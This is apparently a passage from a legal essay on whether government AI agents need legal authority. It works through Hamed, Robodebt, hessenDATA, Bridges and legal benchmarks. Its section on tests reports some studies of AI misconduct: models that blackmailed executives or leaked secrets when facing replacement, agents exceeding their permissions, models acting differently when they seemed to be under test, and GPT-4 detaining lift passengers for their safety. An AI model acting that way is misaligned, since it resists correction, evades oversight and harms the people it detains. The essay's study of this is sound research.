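The fullest judicial argument for requiring specific authority comes from *Hamed v R* (2011), a decision of the Supreme Court of New Zealand. In 2007 the police hid motion-activated cameras on land owned by the Tūhoe, a Māori people, in the Urewera ranges, because they believed that a group was training there with firearms and Molotov cocktails. They had search warrants, but the relevant statute allowed warrants only for things already on the land, and no statute authorised secret filming. All five judges agreed that the officers had trespassed. The court excluded most of the film against the defendants who faced only firearms charges, but admitted it against four who also faced a charge of belonging to an organised criminal group.

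Chief Justice Sian Elias went further than the case required. She thought the secret filming was unlawful even without the trespass, because the police could not point to any law that allowed it. In her view, officials must show authority for everything they do, except when they use the prerogative or do something "purely incidental" to a statutory or prerogative power. She traced the rule to a 1611 case and declined to follow *Malone*. She also relied on the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act, which protects people from unreasonable searches and requires any limit on rights to be "prescribed by law".

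New Zealand's Court of Appeal and Law Commission had both pointed out that the police lacked a power to film people secretly, but Parliament had not provided one. Within weeks of the judgment, Parliament passed a temporary Act that let the police continue using hidden cameras, and permanent legislation followed in 2012. Although the cameras came back, the judgment made Parliament debate the power and set its limits, which the British government avoided for years after *Malone*. The episode also suggests that requiring authority won't necessarily leave the police without a power for long when legislators think it is important.

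The rule in *Malone* survived in New Zealand for cases without a trespass. In *Lorigan v R* (2012), police who suspected a man of dealing drugs put a camera on his neighbour's property, with the neighbour's permission, and filmed people going in and out. The Court of Appeal held that they needed no authority. Mortimer agrees, because anyone may film a public street from their own land. On Elias's view, the filming was unlawful because the police do not have the same liberty as private people.

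A later case limited this freedom. During a traffic stop in 2019, an officer photographed Mahia Tamiefuna on a public footpath and put the picture on a police database. 1News (2025) reports that his clothes matched those of a robber filmed by a security camera three days earlier, and the photograph became key evidence at his trial. In its *Respondent submissions*, the Crown defended the officer by arguing that the common law empowers the police to collect intelligence to detect crime. A power that broad would cover a photograph of almost anyone, so, like the general power of competence, it would satisfy a demand for some authority without limiting officials much.

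In 2023 the Court of Appeal held that the third source did not cover the photograph. No Right Turn (2023), a New Zealand politics blog, quotes its reasoning. In earlier cases, what the police did had been incidental to a genuine investigation already under way, but there was no such investigation here. Parliament had also specified when the police may take and keep photographs, which suggested that they had no general freedom to do so. The court still let the conviction stand, but Tamiefuna won his final appeal in *Tamiefuna v R* (Supreme Court of New Zealand, 2025). Allen-Franks (2025) explains in *Police in the wrong over unlawful photo* that the majority decided the prosecution could not use the picture to convict him of an unrelated crime.

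Governments might give AI agents work similar to taking the photograph in *Tamiefuna*. An agent can save a picture of every passer-by, add it to a database and compare it with old footage in seconds. If a single photograph taken outside any investigation is unlawful, a system that did this all day would be far harder to defend legally. But the ruling depended on New Zealand's right against unreasonable searches, so it does not show that officials everywhere need a statute before they look at something in public.

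### Germany and the United States

German law does not require a statute for everything the administration does. The requirement, known as the reservation of law, is strongest where the state intrudes on basic rights, and courts have gradually widened the range of acts that count as intrusions. Prison officials once restricted prisoners' rights through internal regulations alone, on the theory that prisoners stood in a special relationship with the state. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this theory in 1972, in the case of a prisoner whose letter officials had stopped because it insulted the prison governor. The court held that only a statute could justify such a restriction, but gave the legislature time to pass one.

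In 1983 the court applied similar reasoning to personal data. Many people had objected to the questions in a planned federal census and to how officials might use the answers. The court recognised a right to control the disclosure and use of one's personal data, and held that the state may restrict this right only on a clear statutory basis. German police would therefore need a statute to obtain a list of the people at a public meeting.

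The court also requires the legislature to decide "essential" matters itself. Whether a matter is essential depends mainly on how it affects basic rights, and the more strongly it affects them, the more detailed the statute must be. The doctrine covers some decisions that coerce people only mildly. In 1977, for example, the court held that parliaments, not education ministries, had to decide whether to introduce sex education in schools, because it affected parents' and children's rights.

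German courts have usually accepted a budget item as sufficient legal authority for a subsidy. In 2002 the Constitutional Court also held that the federal government could warn the public about a religious movement without a specific statute, because informing the public is part of the government's constitutional role. But the Court found that some of the government's words, such as "destructive" and "pseudo-religious", went too far. German scholars have criticised the decision because a government warning can hurt a small religious group as much as many formal restrictions would.

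In the United States, the best-known treatment of the question is Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that he had no power to do so. Jackson wrote that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, and weakest when the act conflicts with what Congress wants. When Congress has said nothing, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the president and Congress may share power, or in which it is unclear who has it.

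Jackson put the seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and had considered and rejected a power of seizure in 1947. An AI agent that searched only for a prohibition might have missed this, since no statute expressly barred the president from seizing a steel mill. Jackson's approach also rules out a fixed rule that silence permits an act or forbids it. In the zone of twilight, he expected the result to depend more on events than on abstract theory. That may be tolerable for presidents, who face such questions rarely and with legal advice, but it would be a poor instruction for an agent that handles ten thousand requests a day.

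Ordinary federal agencies have less freedom to act. Congress creates them, and the Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. But American courts mostly judge police surveillance by asking whether the Fourth Amendment prohibits it, much as Megarry asked whether any law prohibited the telephone tap. The United States therefore uses both methods, and a rule for all government AI agents would have to account for both.

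### Why the state should lack a private person's liberty

The cases and the literature give four reasons why the police may not keep a list that a neighbour may keep, and these reasons do not all support the same rule. A search of a home and a leaflet about walks in a national park are useful tests, because almost everyone agrees that the search needs legal authority and hardly anyone would want Parliament to approve the leaflet.

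Laws's reason was that a public body has no interests of its own. Liberty lets people lead their lives without explaining themselves, but a council has no life to lead, so a court does it no harm by restraining it. Mortimer finds a related argument in the French jurist Léon Duguit, who denied that the state was a person apart from its citizens and thought its power existed only to provide public services. Laws's reason applies to the leaflet as much as to the search, because a park authority has no interest in expressing itself.

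However, it follows only that public bodies must act for public purposes. A leaflet that helps walkers is not self-serving just because no specific statute authorises it. A purpose rule can still limit what leaflets are used for. In 1984 an English court held that the Inner London Education Authority had misused a power to publish information, because it had paid for an advertising campaign partly to turn the public against government spending limits. The statute let the authority spend public money on informing people, but not on persuading them. An agent that writes leaflets would need to apply that distinction, and a file containing the authority's functions and their purposes would probably be enough for it to do so.

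Democracy gives a stronger reason to require a statute for the search. The people subject to searches can influence the legislature, which debates the power in public and can attach conditions to it. Elias also thought Parliament was better placed than a court to decide how far the police should be able to watch people. Little of this applies to the leaflet. Legislators have already set up the park authority and approved its budget, and voting on each leaflet would waste time they could spend on police powers.

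Megarry thought democracy supported the opposite rule. Tapping needed detailed safeguards, including new offices to operate them, and he did not think judges could invent these. He was right about the safeguards, but a court that treats the police as having no power until Parliament grants one can simply rule against them and leave Parliament to design the safeguards if it wants the power to exist. Megarry's rule meant that Malone and others who objected to tapping had to persuade a government that was content with the law, whereas Elias's rule would have required the government to persuade Parliament. I think this is the best argument for her position, and it is much stronger for secret surveillance than for leaflets, because the victims of secret surveillance seldom know enough to campaign against it.

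The Strasbourg court reasoned that people should be able to predict when the state may listen to their calls or enter their homes. People don't need to plan for minor acts such as the distribution of a leaflet. But predictability requires precise rules, and requiring officials to have some legal authority for every act won't produce them. The general power of competence, for example, covers a huge range of acts without helping anyone foresee them. Publishing detailed limits on what officials may do could make government more predictable even in a country that followed *Malone*.

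Elias's main argument was that requiring legal authority protects people from arbitrary power. "Equivalent liberty for public authorities would destroy individual liberty", she wrote. The search is an obvious case of this, but the leaflet isn't, because a walker can throw it away. Mortimer replies that people lose no liberty when the police do something that infringes nobody's legal rights. If an interest such as privacy deserves protection, he asks, why not make it a civil wrong for anyone to invade it?

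That would solve some problems, but it would also restrict private people. A law strict enough to stop the police from photographing passers-by would also catch journalists, tourists and a woman who films her own street because she is afraid of her former husband. A rule that applied only to public bodies would restrain the police without restraining her. The police, unlike her, can also match a photograph against a national database and arrest the man in it. These other powers make photography more dangerous when the police do it, so it makes sense to require legal authority for taking the photograph and not only for the arrest.

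Together, these reasons support a rule close to the German one. Every public act should serve a purpose the law has given the public body, but specific permission should be required only for coercion, intrusions on people's rights, and choices important enough that elected representatives should make them. "Intrusion" is hard to define. The Department of Health's list would not need specific permission under a narrow definition, but a very wide one might require it even for a leaflet that annoys somebody.

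### Which government agents need strict design

Even under *Malone*, government agents still have to look for legal authority. Without authority, a search of a home would be a trespass and a tax demand would have no legal effect. The readings differ on acts that anyone may do and that change nobody's legal position. The table applies each reading to the search, a list of the people at a public meeting, and the leaflet.

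| Reading | Search of a home | List of people at a meeting | Park leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megarry in *Malone* | Needs authority | Needs none unless it breaks a law | Needs none |
| Lord Sumption in *New College London* | Needs specific statutory authority | Needs specific statutory authority if it infringes legal rights | Ordinary administration |
| Elias in *Hamed* | Needs specific statutory authority | Needs the same if it intrudes on personal freedom | May be incidental to a statutory function |
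| Laws in *Fewings* | Needs positive authority | Needs positive authority | Needs positive authority, which a general function can supply |
| German law | Needs a statute | Needs a statute | The agency's assigned task is enough |

On Megarry's reading, a government would need the stricter design only for agents that could do something otherwise unlawful or give their acts legal effect. Agents that search homes, break into devices or issue tax demands would look for legal authority, while the rest would look for prohibitions. Human rights law has since greatly enlarged the first group in Britain. Article 8 bars the police from interfering with private life unless a sufficiently clear law allows it, so an agent has to look for that law to find out whether the prohibition applies. Even a British police agent that followed *Malone* exactly would therefore need to search for authority before it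 profiled people, as would a New Zealand one. The choice between Megarry and Elias matters more where no such right applies, as may be true of some data that American agencies buy from brokers.

Laws's reading covers every government agent, including the one that writes leaflets. This would be very burdensome if each leaflet needed its own provision, but a general function can supply the authority. English national park authorities, for example, have a statutory purpose of promoting public understanding and enjoyment of their parks. A lawyer could record once that this covers leaflets about walks, and the agent could then write them without asking anyone. The burden of the legality principle depends much more on how many acts need specific authority than on how many need some authority. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan could therefore accept Laws's principle in full and still leave park information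 out of their testing requirement.

On the readings of Elias, Lord Sumption and the German courts, a government would have to divide its agents' work by its effects on people. Agents that make arrests possible, decide on benefits or gather information about identifiable people would need to find a specific rule authorising them before they acted. Others could work within a recorded list of their agency's functions. An agent's job title would not reliably show which group it belonged in. Suppose the park authority gives its leaflet agent access to car park records so that it can estimate visitor numbers. The agent could then find out which visitors came together and how often, and an official might ask it to. It would be safer to base the requirement on what an agent can open and do, and to apply the stricter rule as soon as it uses records about named people.

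Scale may also turn harmless work into an intrusion. A ranger needs no statute to remember a regular visitor's car. But an agent that records every car in every national park for ten years builds a history of people's movements, even if each entry is harmless on its own. Megarry confined his ruling to taps on a particular person's telephone line, and Elias warned that technology now makes surveillance impossible to resist anywhere. A public body that approved the agent for one car park should therefore need a new legal basis before connecting the rest.

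## Whether automated systems can stay within legal authority

Requiring a government agent to find legal authority helps only if the agent, or the people who set it up, can tell what the law allows. Governments automated decisions long before AI agents existed, and courts and inquiries have found some of those systems unlawful. Their legal faults differed, so a check for authority would have caught some of the systems and missed others. Tests of AI models also help show whether a machine could do the checking.

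### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits that it thought it had overpaid. Before that, compliance officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which employers had reported more income to the tax office than the claimant had declared. They looked for an explanation in the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked her employers for details. The new scheme was meant to handle 866,857 such discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without human work. Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, explains the change in an overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

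The software prompted claimants to explain the discrepancy online. If someone did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be the whole financial year.

Suppose a student works for the first 13 fortnights of the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, then claims a benefit for the other 13. For simplicity, assume that a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit is reduced by 50 cents for each further dollar. The student earns nothing while on benefit and reports this, so she owes nothing. But her employer has reported A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 in each of 26 fortnights. Using that average, she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in every fortnight on benefit. This produces a debt of A$2,600, which a 10% penalty raises to A$2,860.

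Austaxpolicy points out that students were an obvious group to suffer from this because the academic and tax years do not coincide. Many other claimants also had irregular work.

The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on a person's actual earnings in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. An annual average could not show those earnings. The royal commission also found no evidence that anyone had considered which power allowed the department to demand explanations, or what grounds it had for the penalty. A penalty required proof that the claimant had failed to report a change in income, and the average did not prove that either.

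In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement of a class action over the scheme. The court put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount.

### What officials knew

The Department of Human Services ran the payments and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of policy. In late 2014 Social Services' own lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015 a document for ministers said the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes.

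Less than two weeks later, a draft cabinet paper said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the conduct of six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues in the policy department while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

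The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the Robodebt scheme complied with the law. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The government stopped only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method were unlawful.

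### Whether an authority check would have stopped it

Checking only for a relevant power would probably not have stopped the debts, because the department had the power to recover overpayments. But nobody had established that the student had been overpaid, so the conditions for using that power were not met. To stay within the law, an agent would have had to read the rule on fortnightly income, see that an annual total could not satisfy it, and refuse to issue the demand. An agent that looked only for prohibitions might not have found one against averaging annual income over 26 fortnights.

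Much would also have depended on whose reading of the statute the agent had to accept. Relying on the department's lawyers would have worked well in 2014, because their advice was unfavourable. But an agent told to rely on the department's latest advice would have carried on after the policy department obtained a more favourable opinion in 2017. The royal commission found that opinion to be wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

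The agent would have been more useful if it could also have told someone outside the department why it had stopped. Robodebt's designers could have responded to a refusal by rewriting the instructions, much as officials rewrote the cabinet paper. A refusal reported automatically to the Ombudsman or a court would have been harder to hide than a memo from 2014.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended something similar for people. It said officials should state in every new budget proposal whether it needs a change in the law, and include any legal advice on that question when they send the proposal to other agencies and cabinet ministers. It also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services and a body to audit them, and said departments should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The first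 recommendation is in effect a check on legal authority at the design stage, which is the best time to make it for a scheme that applies one method to everybody.

### Permission to automate

Germany's general rule on fully automated official decisions is Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017. It covers administrative acts, which are decisions with direct legal effect on someone, such as a permit or an order to pay. An authority may fully automate such an act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves the authority no discretion and no "margin of assessment", meaning room to judge whether a vague statutory term applies.

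Under the first condition, an agent has a fairly clear way to check whether the law lets the authority act through it. The second condition is more restrictive, because many statutes give officials discretion, and an AI agent is most useful where there are choices to make. Under section 35a, an agent could prepare discretionary decisions but not issue them alone.

Germany has separate rules for tax and welfare, and both let authorities fully automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A German Robodebt would have fallen under the more permissive welfare rule. It would still have been unlawful if it had charged people for debts they didn't owe, since permission to use a computer does not change the conditions for a debt. Throughout Robodebt, Australia's social security legislation also let the head of the department arrange for computer programs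 to make decisions.

Section 35a also does not cover work that changes no one's legal position. Software that compiles a profile of a suspect issues no administrative act, however much the profile reveals. German law controls that work through the right to decide how others use one's personal data, which the Federal Constitutional Court recognised in the census case.

### A statute that allowed too much

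In a case about police software, the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) applied that right to two state laws, which Hesse had passed in 2018 and Hamburg in 2019. Both laws expressly authorized the police to link separate databases and search them together. Police in Hesse used this power thousands of times a year through a platform called hessenDATA, while police in Hamburg had not yet used it.

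The court held that automated analysis can intrude on people's rights more than collecting the data did, because it produces new information about them. The laws put almost no limit on the methods of analysis or on which data the police could use, including data about people with no connection to a crime. The police could create full profiles "with just one click", according to the court's summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). The court required such a broad power to be limited to cases of identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty, but the laws allowed analysis as a precaution against future crimes from a long list.

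An agent that required positive authority would not have prevented this wrong, because it would have found a statute describing exactly what it was about to do and gone ahead. To refuse, it would have had to conclude that the statute was unconstitutional before the court did.

After the ruling, an agent could have been more useful. The court declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, on certain conditions. The police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow, and they had to explain this in writing each time. They could not use data from certain intrusive methods, such as bugging homes or tapping phones. Software can easily refuse to run a search without a written explanation, or exclude records labelled as coming from a phone tap, but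 judging whether the explanation is adequate is much harder.

The judgment also gives legislators a way to permit simpler tools. If a law restricts data and methods so tightly that the software only speeds up what officers could realistically find out by hand, it may be enough for officers to respect the purposes for which the data was collected. This suggests that an agent's authority should specify its methods as well as its task. A power to search three databases for a name would not cover an agent that used them to predict who was dangerous.

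The court judged the laws by what they allowed, even though the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. This matters for AI agents because a supplier can upgrade the model behind an agent overnight. People are also unlikely to discover what the upgraded agent has found out about them. GFF, a German civil liberties group that supported the case and has since challenged other police laws, notes that those affected know nothing of the analysis or of any covert surveillance that follows.

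### Facial recognition in South Wales

The fault in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) lay between the other two faults. South Wales Police used cameras to scan faces in public and compare them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to the police using them when he was in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest against an arms fair in 2018. The software almost immediately deleted the facial data of people who did not match.

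No statute dealt specifically with live facial recognition. The force relied on the common-law power of the police to prevent and detect crime, together with data protection legislation, a code of practice on surveillance cameras and its own policies. In 2019 the High Court held that this was enough. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category, people about whom the police wanted intelligence, could cover almost anyone. The use of the cameras was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires.

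Suppose an officer had asked an AI agent to add a peaceful protester to the watchlist. If the agent had needed only a rule that covered the request, it would have complied under the intelligence category. If it had also required the rule to be reasonably precise, it would have refused, and the Court of Appeal would have agreed. But two High Court judges had found the same rules adequate after full argument, so a sensible agent could have complied or refused. It should at least have reported that the legal basis was doubtful.

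The force also lost because it had not met two duties that applied in advance. Its assessment of the effects on data protection was deficient, and it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. An agent that checked only whether the force had a legal power to act would have missed both failures. An agent can check whether an assessment exists, but the force has to arrange the tests for bias.

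The force could respond to the Court of Appeal's ruling by writing stricter policies, because the court did not require a new Act of Parliament. In Hesse, the legislature had to act. An agent moved from Cardiff to Frankfurt would need a different standard for sufficient authority, even though both courts were protecting people from police discretion.

### What legal benchmarks measure

All three cases involved software that followed fixed instructions or searched data. An AI agent that reads statutes might do better, and models have become better at legal tests. Lawfare's *Proceedings* notes that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading set of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Newer models have since overtaken o3 and GPT-5, and the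 *Proceedings* warns that its discussion could soon be out of date.

Good exam results are a weak guide to how an agent would perform in a police force. A student can usually tell from an exam question that there is a legal problem, but an official who asks an agent for a list of people at a meeting won't point one out. The *Proceedings* recommends asking whether a benchmark's questions resemble real cases and whether they have leaked into the models' training data. A model trained on a hundred essays about *Entick* may recognise Halifax's warrant but fail to spot the same fault in a new form.

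Law also varies by place, so a high score on American questions is weak evidence that a model knows whether police in New Zealand need legal authority to film a street. The material that models learn from also has gaps and errors. The *Proceedings* reports that briefs from the largest law firms frequently contain errors, and that judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. It also separates tests of a model alone from tests of a larger system or of a person using one. A government agent with a database of statutes might do much better than the model alone if the database is current, or much worse if it is missing a recent amendment.

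Some powers depend on what is reasonable, as when an officer needs reasonable grounds to search someone. A study described in the *Proceedings* compared models with people on judgments of this kind. When deciding whether someone was negligent, both jurors and models tend to give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. This similarity is reassuring if a model is used to predict a jury's decision, but less reassuring if it is used to restrain an official whose colleagues all use the same bad practice.

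Some LegalBench questions concern official power, such as whether a US federal court has jurisdiction over a dispute between citizens of different states. The question includes the rule, and the model has to apply it to the facts. That would test the step at which Robodebt failed, but not whether a model can search a body of law, find that nothing authorizes an act, and stop.

### Tests of refusal

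Hernandez Delgado reports a 2025 experiment that tested whether models refuse unlawful requests. Researchers gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit breaches of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave reasoned refusals most often, 80% of the time.

These are good results for overt requests involving obvious crimes, but a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. A test also needs lawful requests, to count mistaken refusals. And because the prompts asked for things the law forbids, the scores don't show how a model would handle an act that is legal for a private person but unauthorised for an official.

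A model may also break a rule it has been given. Hernandez Delgado describes experiments by Anthropic in which 16 models worked for simulated companies. When the models faced replacement, or a conflict between their goal and the company's, some blackmailed executives or leaked secrets. Instructions forbidding this behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. The scenarios were artificial, but the intrusions by laboratories' agents in 2026 show that agents can also exceed their permissions outside a simulation.

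Hernandez Delgado's main criticism of law-following AI follows from such results. She accepts the legal half of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, because Spain and the United Kingdom already impose duties on certain funds that are not legal persons, but she doubts the technical half. O'Keefe and colleagues present law as a better target than human values, but she argues that a clearer target does not make an agent more likely to stick to it. An agent may comply only while it is being tested. In another experiment she cites, five of 25 models responded differently to harmful requests depending on whether they appeared to be under test or in use.

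This is a serious objection to relying on a single test before deployment, and she recommends repeated tests and monitoring during use. It is a weaker objection to an authority requirement that doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. A separate program could block every search that arrived without a legal basis and a case number. The agent could still supply a false basis, but an auditor can find a false record.

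Her other criticism is harder to answer this way. An agent that follows the letter of the law may look for loopholes, but to follow its spirit the agent has to make the moral and social judgments that law was supposed to replace. A public body's agent has to consider the spirit of the law, because the body can lawfully use a power only for its proper purpose. Still, what Parliament wanted a power for is a narrower question than what is right. Lawyers can answer it from the statute's text, its history and earlier cases, though they sometimes disagree.

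### When models read a rule differently

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) measured how often models disagree about what a rule requires. The researchers asked five openly available models whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as a rule to show caution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in more than 85%.

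They measured disagreement by entropy. If *p* is the share of models that give a particular verdict, the entropy is

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

added up over the possible verdicts. It is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when one of them dissents and about 0.97 when they split three to two. He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told the models to use one of twelve methods of interpretation, adapted from those that judges use. Disagreement was usually lower than when the models had no guidance, though which methods helped depended on the rule.

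Models might agree more about statutes than about "be cautious", because statutes are often more precise and come with definitions and decided cases. But the results give a reason to specify how an agent should interpret the law, rather than leave that to whichever model the agency buys. They do not show which method of interpretation is right, and neither would agreement between models. Five models could all accept income averaging, the wrong method that Robodebt applied consistently to hundreds of thousands of people.

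All five models that He and colleagues tested tended to read rules broadly. Reading a prohibition broadly makes an agent more cautious, but reading a power broadly makes it think it may do more. A model that reads both "do not harass" and "may collect information" broadly will be too strict with private users and too lenient with the police. The study did not test statutes that grant powers, so it is unclear whether the tendency would carry over. If it did, an agency would need to tell its agent to read intrusive powers narrowly, as English courts do when general words would infringe a fundamental right.

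He and his colleagues also reduced disagreement by having software rewrite the rules. A company may do this with its own constitution, but an agent that rewrote a statute to make it clearer would be changing the law it was supposed to obey. The agent could more properly send the unclear passage to someone with the power to amend it.

One of their examples shows how an AI system can treat a general duty as if it were legal authority. They told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. Passengers had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety and released them only later. It treated its good purpose as permission to detain people, without checking whether it had been given that power. GPT-4 is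 an old model and this was one conversation, but officials commonly make the same error.

### Testing for authority directly

In 2025, Hernandez Delgado noted that there was no agreed benchmark for legal compliance and sketched one. It would measure whether a model recognises and refuses unlawful requests, how well it explains its refusals, whether it keeps refusing under pressure over several turns, and how often it refuses lawful requests. This would be considerably better than counting refusals. A test of whether a system stays within its legal authority would also need to include requests that the law does not address.

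Such a test could keep the task the same and change the user or the law. An agent might profile the people at a public meeting, first for a consultancy and then for a police force in a country where the police need a statute to do so. In one version, a statute clearly authorises the profile. In others, the statute has been repealed, gives the power to a different official, or sets conditions that the facts don't meet. If no prohibition applies, the consultancy's agent should act in every version, and the police agent only in the first. An agent that behaved identically for both users would be checking only for prohibitions, whatever reasons it gave. In disputed cases such as *Bridges*, the best response would be to say that the authority is doubtful and ask.

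The number of test questions also matters. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. For 322 correct answers out of 322, that is about 0.9%, or about 8,000 errors in 866,857 cases, even if the test cases resemble the real ones. To rule out more than 100 errors at that scale, an agency would need about 26,000 correct answers in a row.

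Even then, the calculation covers only independent errors. In Robodebt, one misreading of the statute affected every debt that rested on averaging alone. If the people who wrote the test had shared that misreading, they would have marked each unlawful demand as correct, and a longer test would only have made them more confident.

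## When a private company's AI agent counts as the state

A test under which a police force's agent should behave differently from a consultancy's is useful only if people can tell which agent works for the state. They often can't, because governments buy much of their software from private companies and pay some of them to do public work. American courts have dealt with similar problems since the nineteenth century under the state-action doctrine. They developed it in cases about inns, nursing homes and prison doctors, and have only begun to apply it to software.

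### From innkeepers to city managers

The doctrine goes back to the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, in which the Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down Congress's 1875 ban on racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids any "state" to deny people due process or the equal protection of the laws, and the Court concluded that Congress could not use it to regulate a private innkeeper. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought that railways, inns and theatres were in effect instruments of the state, since the law gave them duties to the public. Congress banned much of the same discrimination in 1964, but it did so under its power over interstate commerce, so the 1883 rule survived.

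The rule also protects private choices. The Supreme Court wrote in *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* that the First Amendment's free speech clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". A newspaper may refuse to print a letter because it dislikes the writer's politics, but a government press office that excluded people for that reason would likely violate the clause.

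If the Constitution never bound private parties, a government could escape it by paying a company to do its work. Courts therefore sometimes treat a private party as a "state actor", which must respect constitutional rights as an official would. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) sorts the cases into three tests: whether the private party performs a traditional government function, whether the state compelled its conduct, and whether the two acted jointly. The Supreme Court has called deciding what counts as the state's conduct "a matter of normative judgment", and lower courts weigh many facts together rather than apply the tests mechanically.

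The 2019 *Halleck* decision shows how narrow the public-function test is. New York City had chosen a private non-profit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network (MNN), to run cable television channels that were open to the public. Two producers claimed that MNN had banned them because of their views. The Court held, by five votes to four, that MNN was not a state actor, because running such channels has not traditionally been done only by governments. Running elections meets that standard, but very little else does. Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a summary of the decision, notes that a company does not become a state actor merely because it has a government licence, contract or monopoly, or because it is extensively regulated.

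The majority in *Halleck* wanted to protect private owners' freedom to decide who speaks on their property. The American Constitution Society's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* objects that New York law had already denied cable companies any editorial control over public access channels, so the ruling protected a freedom that did not exist. That criticism also matters for government contractors, because a company that must follow an agency's instructions in every detail has little freedom for the doctrine to protect.

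In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), New York nursing homes decided that some patients needed less intensive care, and the state adjusted its payments to match. The patients argued that they were owed notice and a hearing, as they would have been if the state had made the decision. The Court disagreed because doctors had made the decision, even though they recorded patients' needs on a form the state had designed. A state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave "significant encouragement". A state's close involvement in a private organization can also be enough. In 2001 the Court held that a private association for school sports was a state actor because most of its members were public schools and their officials largely ran it.

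*West v. Atkins* (1988) concerned a private doctor who treated inmates of a North Carolina prison under a contract. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he was a state actor when treating them. The state had a constitutional duty to provide medical care to people it had imprisoned, and it could not shed that duty by hiring a contractor. The prisoner could not choose another doctor, so it made no difference that most doctors work privately.

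James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, used one Facebook page for family news and city announcements. He blocked Kevin Lindke, who had criticised the city's response to the pandemic, and said he had been acting privately. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the blocking was state action only if Freed had actual authority to speak for the state on the matter and purported to use that authority in the posts concerned. An official appearance is therefore not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Lindke v. Freed and Government Officials' Use of Social Media* explains that the authority can come from written law or settled custom. If a company's AI agent sent letters on a benefits agency's letterhead without the agency's permission, *Lindke* would be a reason to doubt that the letters were the state's, although courts might treat a contractor differently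 from an official.

### Software vendors as state actors

Crawford and Schultz argue that courts should sometimes treat companies that sell AI systems to governments as state actors. Their best example is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's unemployment agency began using in October 2013 to detect benefits fraud. When records didn't match, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice form. One question was why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, and the possible answers included "I needed the money". If she did not reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, the software found that she had committed fraud.

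Many forms went to online accounts that people had stopped using. The federal trial court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which heard the claimants' lawsuit, found that the form did not explain what the agency suspected. Penalties could reach four times the overpayment. A law professor who represented claimants testified that 93% of more than 22,000 fraud findings were wrong. The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015.

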